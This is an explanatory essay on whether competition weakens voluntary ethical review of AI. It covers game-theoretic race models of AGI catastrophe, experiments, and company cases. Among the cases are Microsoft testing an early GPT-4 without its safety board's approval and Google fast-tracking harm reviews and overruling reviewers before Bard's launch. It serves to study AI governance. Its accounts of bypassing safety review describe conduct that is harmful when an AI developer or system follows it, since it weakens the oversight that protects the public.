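# Whether competition between states or firms weakens voluntary ethical review in AI development

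## What voluntary ethical review is and how competition could weaken it

Companies and universities that build artificial intelligence (AI) review much of their work for possible harms, although no law requires them to. They convene ethics panels, test models before release, publish commitments about how they will respond if a test reveals a danger, and let outsiders probe their systems. Researchers have worried for years that competition weakens this voluntary review. A company that expects a rival to launch first has a reason to review its work less carefully. Governments also have a reason to allow this if they fear another country's lead.

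Voluntary ethical review is an examination of a project's possible harms, before or during the work, that the developer accepts although the law does not require it. The people who carry it out, inside or outside the developer, form a review body. Review can be voluntary even when the developer is under pressure to accept it. For example, a university laboratory may have to pass a review to get a grant, and a company may adopt one because its staff insist. If a legislature later requires the same review, it is no longer voluntary, even if the people and the paperwork stay the same.

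### The contrast with hospital ethics committees

Medicine is the familiar example of required review. When a hospital or university experiments on people, its research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve each study before it starts. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, trace the American system to the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated. Most jurisdictions now require ethics review of biomedical studies by law, according to *EthicAlly* (2025). In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires review of research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

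Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, in eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, these boards can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. Approval normally takes a majority of the members at a meeting that includes at least one person whose main concerns are not scientific. The board reviews the study again at least once a year and can suspend it after unexpected serious harm. The hospital's managers may reject a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one without the board's approval. That last rule matters most for the comparison with AI, because it stops the people who would gain from the research from overruling a refusal.

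Legal backing does not guarantee careful ethical review. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that inspectors visit few of the roughly 2,300 American boards under federal health oversight. One agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year. Some boards are also businesses that compete for the studies they judge.

Most AI research never reaches such a board. The federal definition of a human subject covers living people from whom an investigator gathers data by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A team that improves an algorithm usually does neither, and Bernstein and colleagues report that many boards decline such projects. A board that accepted one would still have to ignore most of what worries critics of AI, because under the rules it should not weigh the "possible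 long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) also contrasts this limit with the approach of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that began asking authors to discuss the wider consequences of their papers.

What AI has instead is a set of looser arrangements, which take four forms:

- Bodies inside companies: panels of staff or invited outsiders who examine a project or a release.
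- Written safety commitments: published promises to test for certain dangers and to act in a stated way on finding them. A commitment is conditional if its demands loosen when rivals do not accept the same ones.
- Outside and peer evaluation: scrutiny by researchers elsewhere, including rival developers and independent evaluators. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access close to an employee's.
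- Professional norms: the standards of conduct that engineers and scientists expect of one another, whoever employs them.

### What makes a review effective

A review is effective if it ends before the decision is made, the reviewers have the relevant information, the review can change the outcome, and outsiders can see the results. A company can hold a review that meets none of these conditions, as a hypothetical case shows.

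The company plans to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. On a Monday, its managers announce a launch in ten days because a competitor has announced something similar. The review panel meets that Thursday, after the company has decided to launch and the sales staff have signed the first customers. The panel reads a summary of tests on an earlier version, which, unlike the version for sale, could not run programs by itself. The panel still sees enough to recommend another month of testing. Its charter requires the head of product to consider this advice. She considers it but keeps the date, because she concludes that the model's marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little to the risk already present, for example from the competitor's product. On launch day, the company truthfully states that its panel examined the model before release, but nobody outside learns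 what the panel recommended or which version it had read about.

Five competent people may have done honest work on that panel without affecting the release. The number of companies with review bodies is therefore a poor measure of how much review takes place.

Existing arrangements tend to meet some of the criteria and miss others. Ethics requirements at AI conferences apply to every author who submits, but as Bernstein and colleagues point out, they take effect only at the end of the research, when the data and methods are already fixed. Checklists and drop-in advice can come earlier but reach only those who volunteer. At Stanford University, Bernstein and colleagues set up a board whose review researchers had to complete before an AI grant programme released its money. The board handled 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey afterwards, 58% said that it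 had influenced the design of their project, although the funder kept the final decision. This is some evidence that reviewers without a veto can change the work if they are involved early enough. However, the figure is self-reported, and no product launch depended on the outcome of the review.

### Competition, races and rival states

A race is competition in which being first brings a much larger reward than being second. Most competition is not a race. For example, if two firms sell accounting software and one ships a month late, it loses roughly a month's sales. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a similar definition of a race and lists what the winner might gain in AI: customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce talent, data and hardware.

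A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters for review. Suppose that a month of review lowers a company's chance of launching first from 50% to 40%. The expected cost of the month is that loss of probability multiplied by the gap between the two prizes. With first place worth $100 million and second place $80 million, the month costs $2 million. With second place worth only $10 million, it costs $9 million. A review that would save the company $5 million in lawsuits and lost reputation pays for itself when the runner-up gets $80 million and fails to when the runner-up gets $10 million, though the danger to the public is the same. (The numbers are invented.)

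A race in this sense does not need an end point. Askell and colleagues accept that AI development may be an endless contest to stay ahead, but they think their analysis still holds if leading brings at least a moderate advantage and no company's lead is yet secure.

A paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two AI races, one among around five companies and the other between two superpowers. Companies compete for revenue under laws that governments can enforce, whereas states compete for military and economic advantage or for prestige, with no comparable authority above them. States also write the rules that companies work under. A government that believes it is in a race can therefore weaken review even at firms under no commercial pressure to hurry, by pressing them to move faster or by discouraging caution.

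In practice, rivalry between states and rivalry between firms overlap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes large technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. A firm can cite this national rivalry when it wants relief from rules that slow it down against commercial competitors. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from a Washington think tank, argues that talk of an "arms race" rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new ones. On that view, belief in a race could do harm even where it is doubtful that a race exists.

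### The argument in four premises

Put as explicitly as possible, the case that competition weakens voluntary review runs as follows.

Premise 1: Review costs a developer time or products, and being first pays.

Premise 2: A developer with rivals therefore chooses less caution than it would choose alone.

Premise 3: Those under review can shorten, narrow or overrule a voluntary review.

Premise 4: No other force makes up the difference.

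Conclusion: Competition weakens voluntary ethical review.

The underlying worry had appeared in print by 2017. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quoted a principle that asks AI teams to cooperate "to avoid corner cutting on safety standards", and Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the Precipice*, reported concern that a race could tempt developers to skimp on safety and break agreements among themselves. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, stated the worry in a form that applies to review, warning that a race between nations or companies might encourage corner-cutting on governance as well as safety. Askell and two colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, then analyzed the economics of "responsible development" for private firms. The term covers testing, assessing social impact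 before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are close to their reasoning. Premise 3 needs another source, because they discuss how much a company invests in responsible development and say less about who has authority over the people doing that work.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Testing and impact research cost money, and a company that declines to build a certain kind of facial recognition gives up the revenue. But being first is not always an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear, and that some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not as a forecast.

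Premise 2 claims that competition makes a company take less care than it would without rivals. Even without rivals, it would take only as much care as its customers, the courts, its regulators and its own conscience led it to take. The pressure can also spread. If one company cuts its testing to gain speed, the others expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs, and all may end up in about the same order as before with riskier products. Researchers use formal models of races to work out when this happens and how far it goes.

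Premise 3 connects the company's incentives to the review itself. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) makes this point bluntly by saying that voluntary means nobody enforces. That seems too strong, because a company can bind itself by contract, give a panel power over releases, or hand the decision to people its managers cannot dismiss, and the review would still be voluntary in the legal sense. Premise 3 is better read as a claim about how developers usually set up their reviews, and it could be false for some of them.

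Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Drug companies also race to reach the market early and gain a great deal from doing so, yet they do not compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the lowest standard a drug company can get away with. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. However, employees who care about the effects of their work push companies toward safety. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to consider a worst case, but say they do not find that assumption plausible.

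For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts, in three anonymous rounds, to rate 24 risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest, and the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from it at 16.6% if nobody adds new safeguards. However, the definition they rated covers developers and state-like actors together and already includes the idea that racing raises the risk of unsafe releases. The ratings therefore measure how worried the experts are, but can't establish whether competition weakens ethical review, or whose competition does.

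### Why a weakened review is not enough

If a company dissolves its ethics panel in the month a rival overtakes it, competition could explain the decision, but so could several other things. The company may be short of money, which would lead even a monopolist to dismiss staff who bring in no revenue. A new government that dislikes such panels may have come to power. The company may have closed the panel to end the embarrassment of public objections to its members. Or the managers may have changed their minds about the risk, perhaps with good reason, after a year without the harm they feared.

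When a company cuts ethical review to save money, competition may still be the cause, because it can reduce profits. An agreement between competitors on launch dates would not solve this problem, since the pressure comes from low profits rather than the value of being first.

A company's own explanation is weak evidence that competition led it to weaken its ethical review. Managers have an incentive to blame rivals whether or not it is true, because that sounds more respectable than wanting the money. The survival of a review is also weak evidence that competition did not weaken it. A company may expand its review panel from five members to ten when it would have appointed twenty if it had no rivals.

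Isolating the effect of competition would require comparing the same developer with and without a close rival, while its finances, the law, public opinion and its beliefs about the danger stayed the same. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to approximate it. They could follow one company as a competitor closes the gap, if little else changes in those months. They could also compare two products of one company, only one of which has a serious rival, since both answer to the same managers and the same government. In either case, they could measure the four marks by recording how many days before the decision the review ended, which tests the reviewers saw, how often managers overruled them, and how much the company published.

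Comparisons between companies are less reliable than they appear. If the leading developers, with rivals close behind, turned out to review least, competitive pressure might have made them careless. Equally, they might have taken the lead because they were careless from the start, in which case competition selected incautious developers without changing how any of them behaved. The public gets less review either way, but only the first explanation supports premise 2. An experiment can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to work with or without a rival, but its participants have no investors to satisfy and no company to lose.

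## How a race changes the caution developers choose

One way to test the first two premises is to model a simplified race mathematically and calculate how much caution a team would choose. Such models show what must be true for premise 2 to follow from premise 1, that is, for the cost of care and the reward for being first to lead a developer with rivals to take less care than it would alone. They cannot establish how real companies behave.

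### A model in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in *AI & Society* in 2016, introduced a model that many later papers build on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum m, and then chooses a level of caution s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus caution, builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

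In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. They call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds a rival's win. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and one with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. In equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice, all teams choose the same level of caution, s. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by supposing that one team cuts its caution by a tiny amount d.

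The cut raises the team's score by d. This changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than d. The team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and m, so the chance of this is d/m, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI is safe with probability s, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is (d/m) × se.

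The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe by d, so the expected cost is d/n. No team wants to change its caution when the gain equals the cost:

se/m = 1/n, and therefore s = m/(ne).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety, as in the paper. The probability of a disaster is 1 − s.

With m = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 and never cause a disaster. Four teams choose s = 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Suppose the four teams all begin with complete safety. A team that cuts its caution by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and loses 0.01/4 = 0.0025, so every team has a reason to cut. As caution falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain from another cut of 0.01 has dropped to 0.0025, which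 equals the loss, so the teams stop cutting.

A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins the race, and it wins less often when more teams compete. Adding teams therefore lowers the expected harm to each team from being less cautious, without changing the gain. As a result, teams become less cautious even though their attitude to risk stays the same.

Rivals do not always reduce caution. In this example, two teams choose complete safety, just as a team with no rivals would. Caution falls only once n × e exceeds m. This happens when there are many rivals, when each team badly wants the others not to win, or when m is small, so that a team can gain a large advantage by being careless. Premise 2 is therefore false for some races, even in a model that Armstrong and colleagues designed to study the danger of racing.

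In this model, caution means anything that makes the AI safer and slows the team down. Ethical review is one part of it and depends on the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that risk evaluation loses much of its value if the developer cannot hold back when the evaluation shows a danger, and that competitive pressure makes holding back harder. A company could therefore keep all its tests during a race and still lose much of their benefit.

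An obvious objection is that caution may not slow development. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it does, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, makes the same assumption explicitly. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong paper, a reader objected that teams would need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. The reader is surely right about some precautions. A test that catches a model deleting customers' files makes the product better as well as safer, so a company in a hurry would still want to run it.

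To see how much the objection matters, suppose that each unit of caution lowers a team's score by only k units. A cut of d in caution then raises the chance of winning by kd/m, and the equilibrium becomes s = m/(kne). With k = 0.5, the four teams in the example return to complete safety. Halving k raises caution as much as removing half the teams. However, reviewing whether to build a product at all, or whether it harms people who will never buy it, rarely improves what the company sells, so the assumption that caution slows a team down seems reasonable for that kind of review.

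### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its caution depends on its lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with caution s and a lead of L, the runner-up has to be less cautious than the leader by L. It would get s − L by winning and s(1 − e) by staying behind, so it stays behind as long as s is at most L/e. With e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 can choose complete safety (s = 1), but a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a caution of only 0.2.

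For m = 1 and e = 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

In the model, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on the other values, and the order in the table reverses at high values of m. Adding teams can also have the opposite effect from the one in the table. When m = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

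The result about the leader's margin gives premise 2 a testable form. If the result is right, a company should become less careful as a competitor closes the gap, even if the number of competitors stays the same.

These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also considers races in which a small lead improves a competitor's chances without guaranteeing victory. It concludes that races are less dangerous when competitors know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, except when small leads are highly decisive. Competitors compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close.

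Information can also help when a race lasts long enough for firms to react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of AI safety research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, which gives safety research time to catch up. If they are further above it, they race, likely because each further step beyond the threshold in this model adds no more danger than the one before.

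The pause is fragile, because racing at full speed throughout can also be an equilibrium. If the danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, this holds even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a further result, that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is plausible, since a firm that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival has paused.

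The warning from Armstrong and colleagues is a poor reason to keep test results secret. When an outside evaluator publishes a model's capabilities, a rival may learn that it is close enough to overtake the model's developer. But publication could also reassure a rival that has slowed down by showing that others have too.

### Racing when every firm expects to lose

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask whether the teams would be better off if nobody built the AI, a question Armstrong and colleagues do not address. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms believe that reaching AGI first is enormously valuable but could end in catastrophe. The model builds in premise 1 by having each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety.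 Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely once it does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which a firm that reaches AGI expects to lose from it rather than gain, because too little of the industry's effort has gone into safety. Firms still race when their number exceeds this threshold.

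Dziuda explained this behaviour in a 2026 article by the Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. Suppose AGI would be worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe would cost every firm 300, and the probability of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60, while a firm that stays out and lets a rival win expects −0.4 × 300 = −120. Both would prefer the payoff of 0 they would get if nobody built AGI, but a firm that is sure somebody will build it does better by joining the race.

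A company that justifies racing by saying its rivals would build AGI anyway is making a factual claim, and its argument is only as good as the evidence for that claim. If one firm's withdrawal would prevent AGI, or delay it long enough to make it much safer, staying out could be the better choice even for a selfish firm.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. In this region, the size of the possible catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy. The example above shows how this can happen. If the catastrophe cost each firm 3,000 instead of 300, the winner would expect −1,140 and the firm that stayed out −1,200. Winning would still be better by 60, because the catastrophe harms both firms equally. If firms reason this way, an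 ethics panel could convince managers that a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they thought, and they still might not change their decision.

This conclusion holds only if the prize goes almost entirely to the winner. The same paper accepts that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first, and that well-designed legal liability can deter unsafe deployment. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, e is the share of the winner's payoff that a team loses if a rival succeeds instead. With m = 1, four teams choose complete safety as long as e is no higher than 0.25, which means each team would still get at least three quarters of the winner's payoff if a rival succeeded.

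For most AI products, the winner probably doesn't take a large enough share of the rewards to produce the models' more extreme results. The models fit better where managers believe the first firm to reach some level of capability will stay ahead permanently.

Models also disagree about whether more firms make a race more dangerous. Polborn's paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that they do, but his *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) found the reverse a year earlier. In the 2025 model, players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity, and everyone's survival is at risk if the activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Because the two papers reach opposite conclusions from different assumptions, they do not settle whether breaking up or merging AI companies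 would make them more careful. The models agree more about the danger of moving from one competitor to two, although Armstrong and colleagues' example shows that this step can be harmless.

#### Commitments and resources

A firm in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can sometimes do better by committing itself to a slower and safer pace. If the commitment convinces its rivals, they respond by slowing down too, and all of them may end up better off. This needs a commitment that the firm cannot easily drop. Rivals who expect it to speed up again when it falls behind have little reason to slow down themselves. The result therefore supports review that binds a company's managers, and gives much less support to a published intention that they can revise. (Other researchers have modelled voluntary commitments backed by sanctions.)

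Which firm makes the commitment may also matter. In Polborn's earlier model, the most reckless player alone determines whether a given level of dangerous activity is an equilibrium. In such a race, a promise from an already careful firm would probably achieve little.

Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that a firm may support common rules for selfish reasons, because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while continuing to invest billions in it. Racing is therefore weak evidence that these executives are insincere, though the argument does not show that they are sincere.

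Many proposals for slowing AI would limit the computing power that firms can use. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety, since firms can then pay for safety work as well as work on capability. Taking resources away from these firms could therefore delay AGI but make a catastrophe more likely once it arrives. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A public AI project that puts safety first also helps in the model, because its presence can make private competitors more cautious.

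To apply this result, a regulator would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number. That depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI and how dangerous they think it is, which outsiders cannot easily measure. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that poorer developers would be more careful.

### An experiment in which pairs of people race

All these models assume that firms calculate their interests and act on them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed what people do in a similar situation. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of the 338 who passed a comprehension test and finished in time. Participants were paired, and the two in each pair played companies racing each other to develop a technology.

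In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further by the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or the two split it if they were level.

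Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The rules give each player a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each end with 59 units. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize, and the risk of a setback is only 10% even in the 90% group. The player's expected earnings rise to about 99 units. But if both choose Unsafe every round, they tie again and face the full risk. The last column below shows what each would then expect to earn from a nine-round race.

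| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices, from the second round | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 units |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 units |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 units |

The researchers registered two hypotheses before collecting any data, and the results supported neither. People behaved almost identically whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected them to choose Safe more often at 90%. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

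Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing these results. Its members chose Unsafe more often than the other groups, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The comparison is doubtful because the researchers collected each group's data in different months and the groups differed in composition, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Any two players in the 10% group would also earn slightly more if both always chose Unsafe than if both always chose Safe, so their choices may be weak evidence of recklessness.

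The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after their planned tests had failed. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For participants who had just played Safe themselves and were at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. But in the type of regression the researchers had originally planned, the same association narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

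The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without that control). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the association was slightly reversed. Falling behind is also hard to separate from watching a rival take risks, because a player falls behind in this game only when the opponent has chosen Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not isolate the causal effect of one round's action on the next.

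They also simulated a population whose members each followed one of four fixed strategies, such as starting with Safe and then copying the opponent. The simulation reproduced the broad pattern of results, but it fitted best when payoffs only weakly influenced which strategies spread. It therefore adds little evidence that competitive incentives explain what participants did.

The experiment's main limitation for premise 2 is that every participant had a competitor. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment cannot show whether people take less care with a rival than without one. At most, it offers evidence about how carelessness spreads during a race. If people copy an opponent's risky moves, one developer that shortens its review could lead others to shorten theirs, as Askell and colleagues feared. A control group of people working alone, with the same payments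 for speed and the same risk of a setback, would have tested the premise.

### Comparing people with and without competition

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested whether competition affects moral behaviour, though they did not study AI or safety. They asked independent research teams to design online experiments on the question and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. Each design randomly assigned participants to a group that competed or one that did not.

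The designs varied widely. In one, people earned money for each puzzle they reported solving, which gave them a reason to lie. Those in the competitive group could also win a bonus by reporting more than another person. In another, people moved sliders on a screen, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25 players, and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

In a standardised analysis of all 45 designs, Huber and colleagues found that competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). This effect is so small that, if scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the competition group would have behaved worse than one from the comparison group only about 52% of the time. The average shrank to −0.066 when they allowed for four designs in which people had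 dropped out of the two groups at different rates. When they split the designs by other teams' quality ratings, they found some evidence of harm in the lower-rated half but none that met their threshold in the upper half.

The true size of the effect also varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, roughly twice the average effect. Seven designs showed at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, and two that it made them behave better. Huber and colleagues calculate that a researcher who ran one randomly chosen design should expect a result between −0.477 and 0.308. We can therefore learn very little about competition in general from a single experiment. The race experiment also warrants caution because it used only one design and its main findings came from exploratory analysis.

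A team that contributed a design based on a number-guessing game reported in The Conversation (2023) that only the losers became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change. This would fit the idea that being behind matters more than competition itself, and it may deserve more research. But the result is also exploratory, and nobody had replicated it when the team reported it.

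Premise 2 concerns people who take less care in order to win. In 26 of the 45 designs, behaving badly could improve a participant's chance of winning, as in the puzzle experiment, and in the other 19 it could not. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that competition did more harm in the first group, as one would expect it to, but they had limited statistical power to detect a difference.

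Online experiments are not enough to conclude that competition hardly matters for companies' ethical conduct. Participants compete against strangers for small sums, and most will never meet the people they affect. A company may stand to gain billions, which should increase the temptation to act unethically. But it also has a reputation to protect and can expect to deal with the same rivals, customers and courts for years, which should reduce that temptation.

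A small average effect could still matter, because the average developer does not determine the outcome of a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's caution counts. In the experiment of Fernández Domingos and Han, the winners had usually chosen Unsafe more often than the losers, as the rules made likely. If the least careful developer tends to finish first, the public may end up with that developer's product, even if competition made most of the others only slightly less careful.

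Companies also divide the decision among several people. A participant in the race experiment had two minutes to choose between Safe and Unsafe, with nobody to consult. In a company, managers who want to launch may have to overcome objections from colleagues whose job is to look for reasons to wait.

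## Review bodies and release checks inside companies

Colleagues who look for reasons to wait can delay a launch only if the company has given them some power over it. According to Premise 3 of the argument, they usually lack this power because the people under review can shorten, narrow or overrule the review.

Internal reviews tend to follow similar steps. A product team describes what it wants to release, often on a form. Someone sorts the proposals and sends the risky ones to specialists, who test the system, question the team and recommend a launch, a delay or added protections. An executive then decides, and a more senior executive can reverse the decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for the most dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and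 a board committee oversees the process.

The launch date usually comes from outside the review process. Managers may choose it to suit a conference, a customer's contract or a rival's announcement. Reviewers get whatever time remains between the finished model and that date, so if the engineers finish a week late, the review may lose a week.

### Two boards that failed without a race

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-person external advisory council on the ethics of its AI work. The council had no authority over products. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. An academic named to the council also declined to serve. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met, and told the news site Vox that it could not work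 as intended in the current environment. Competitors had no visible role in these events.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board with a record of changing products. In 2019, the company took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In 2022, the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop such attacks. Nine board members resigned, and Smith paused the project. He said he had wanted to start a public discussion and regretted that the members left before the company could address their questions.

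Axon dominated the market for Tasers, so fear of a rival is a poor explanation for Smith's announcement. Premise 3 still held for its board, because a chief executive who felt strongly about a project could go ahead against the board's advice, and members could then only resign in public. A company can therefore overrule its reviewers without competitive pressure, so some failed ethics boards are not evidence of that pressure.

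### Shorter and faster reviews after ChatGPT

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine OpenAI's new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with users in India, without the board's approval. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed his account.

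The board's authority made no difference in India because nobody asked it to review the test. Microsoft had a reason to hurry because it hoped to win search users from Google. But staff might also have thought that a small test did not count as a release, and no public document shows which explanation is right.

The evidence is better for Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, because it comes from Google's own plans and not only from its critics. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to create a "green lane" for faster reviews of possible harms and to reconsider how much risk it would accept. Google replied that it continued to test its AI to make sure it was helpful and safe.

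Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. In April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, had overruled members of her team who judged Bard unready for release. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who considered a limited, experimental launch acceptable. In both accounts, someone other than the specialists who reviewed Bard made the final decision.

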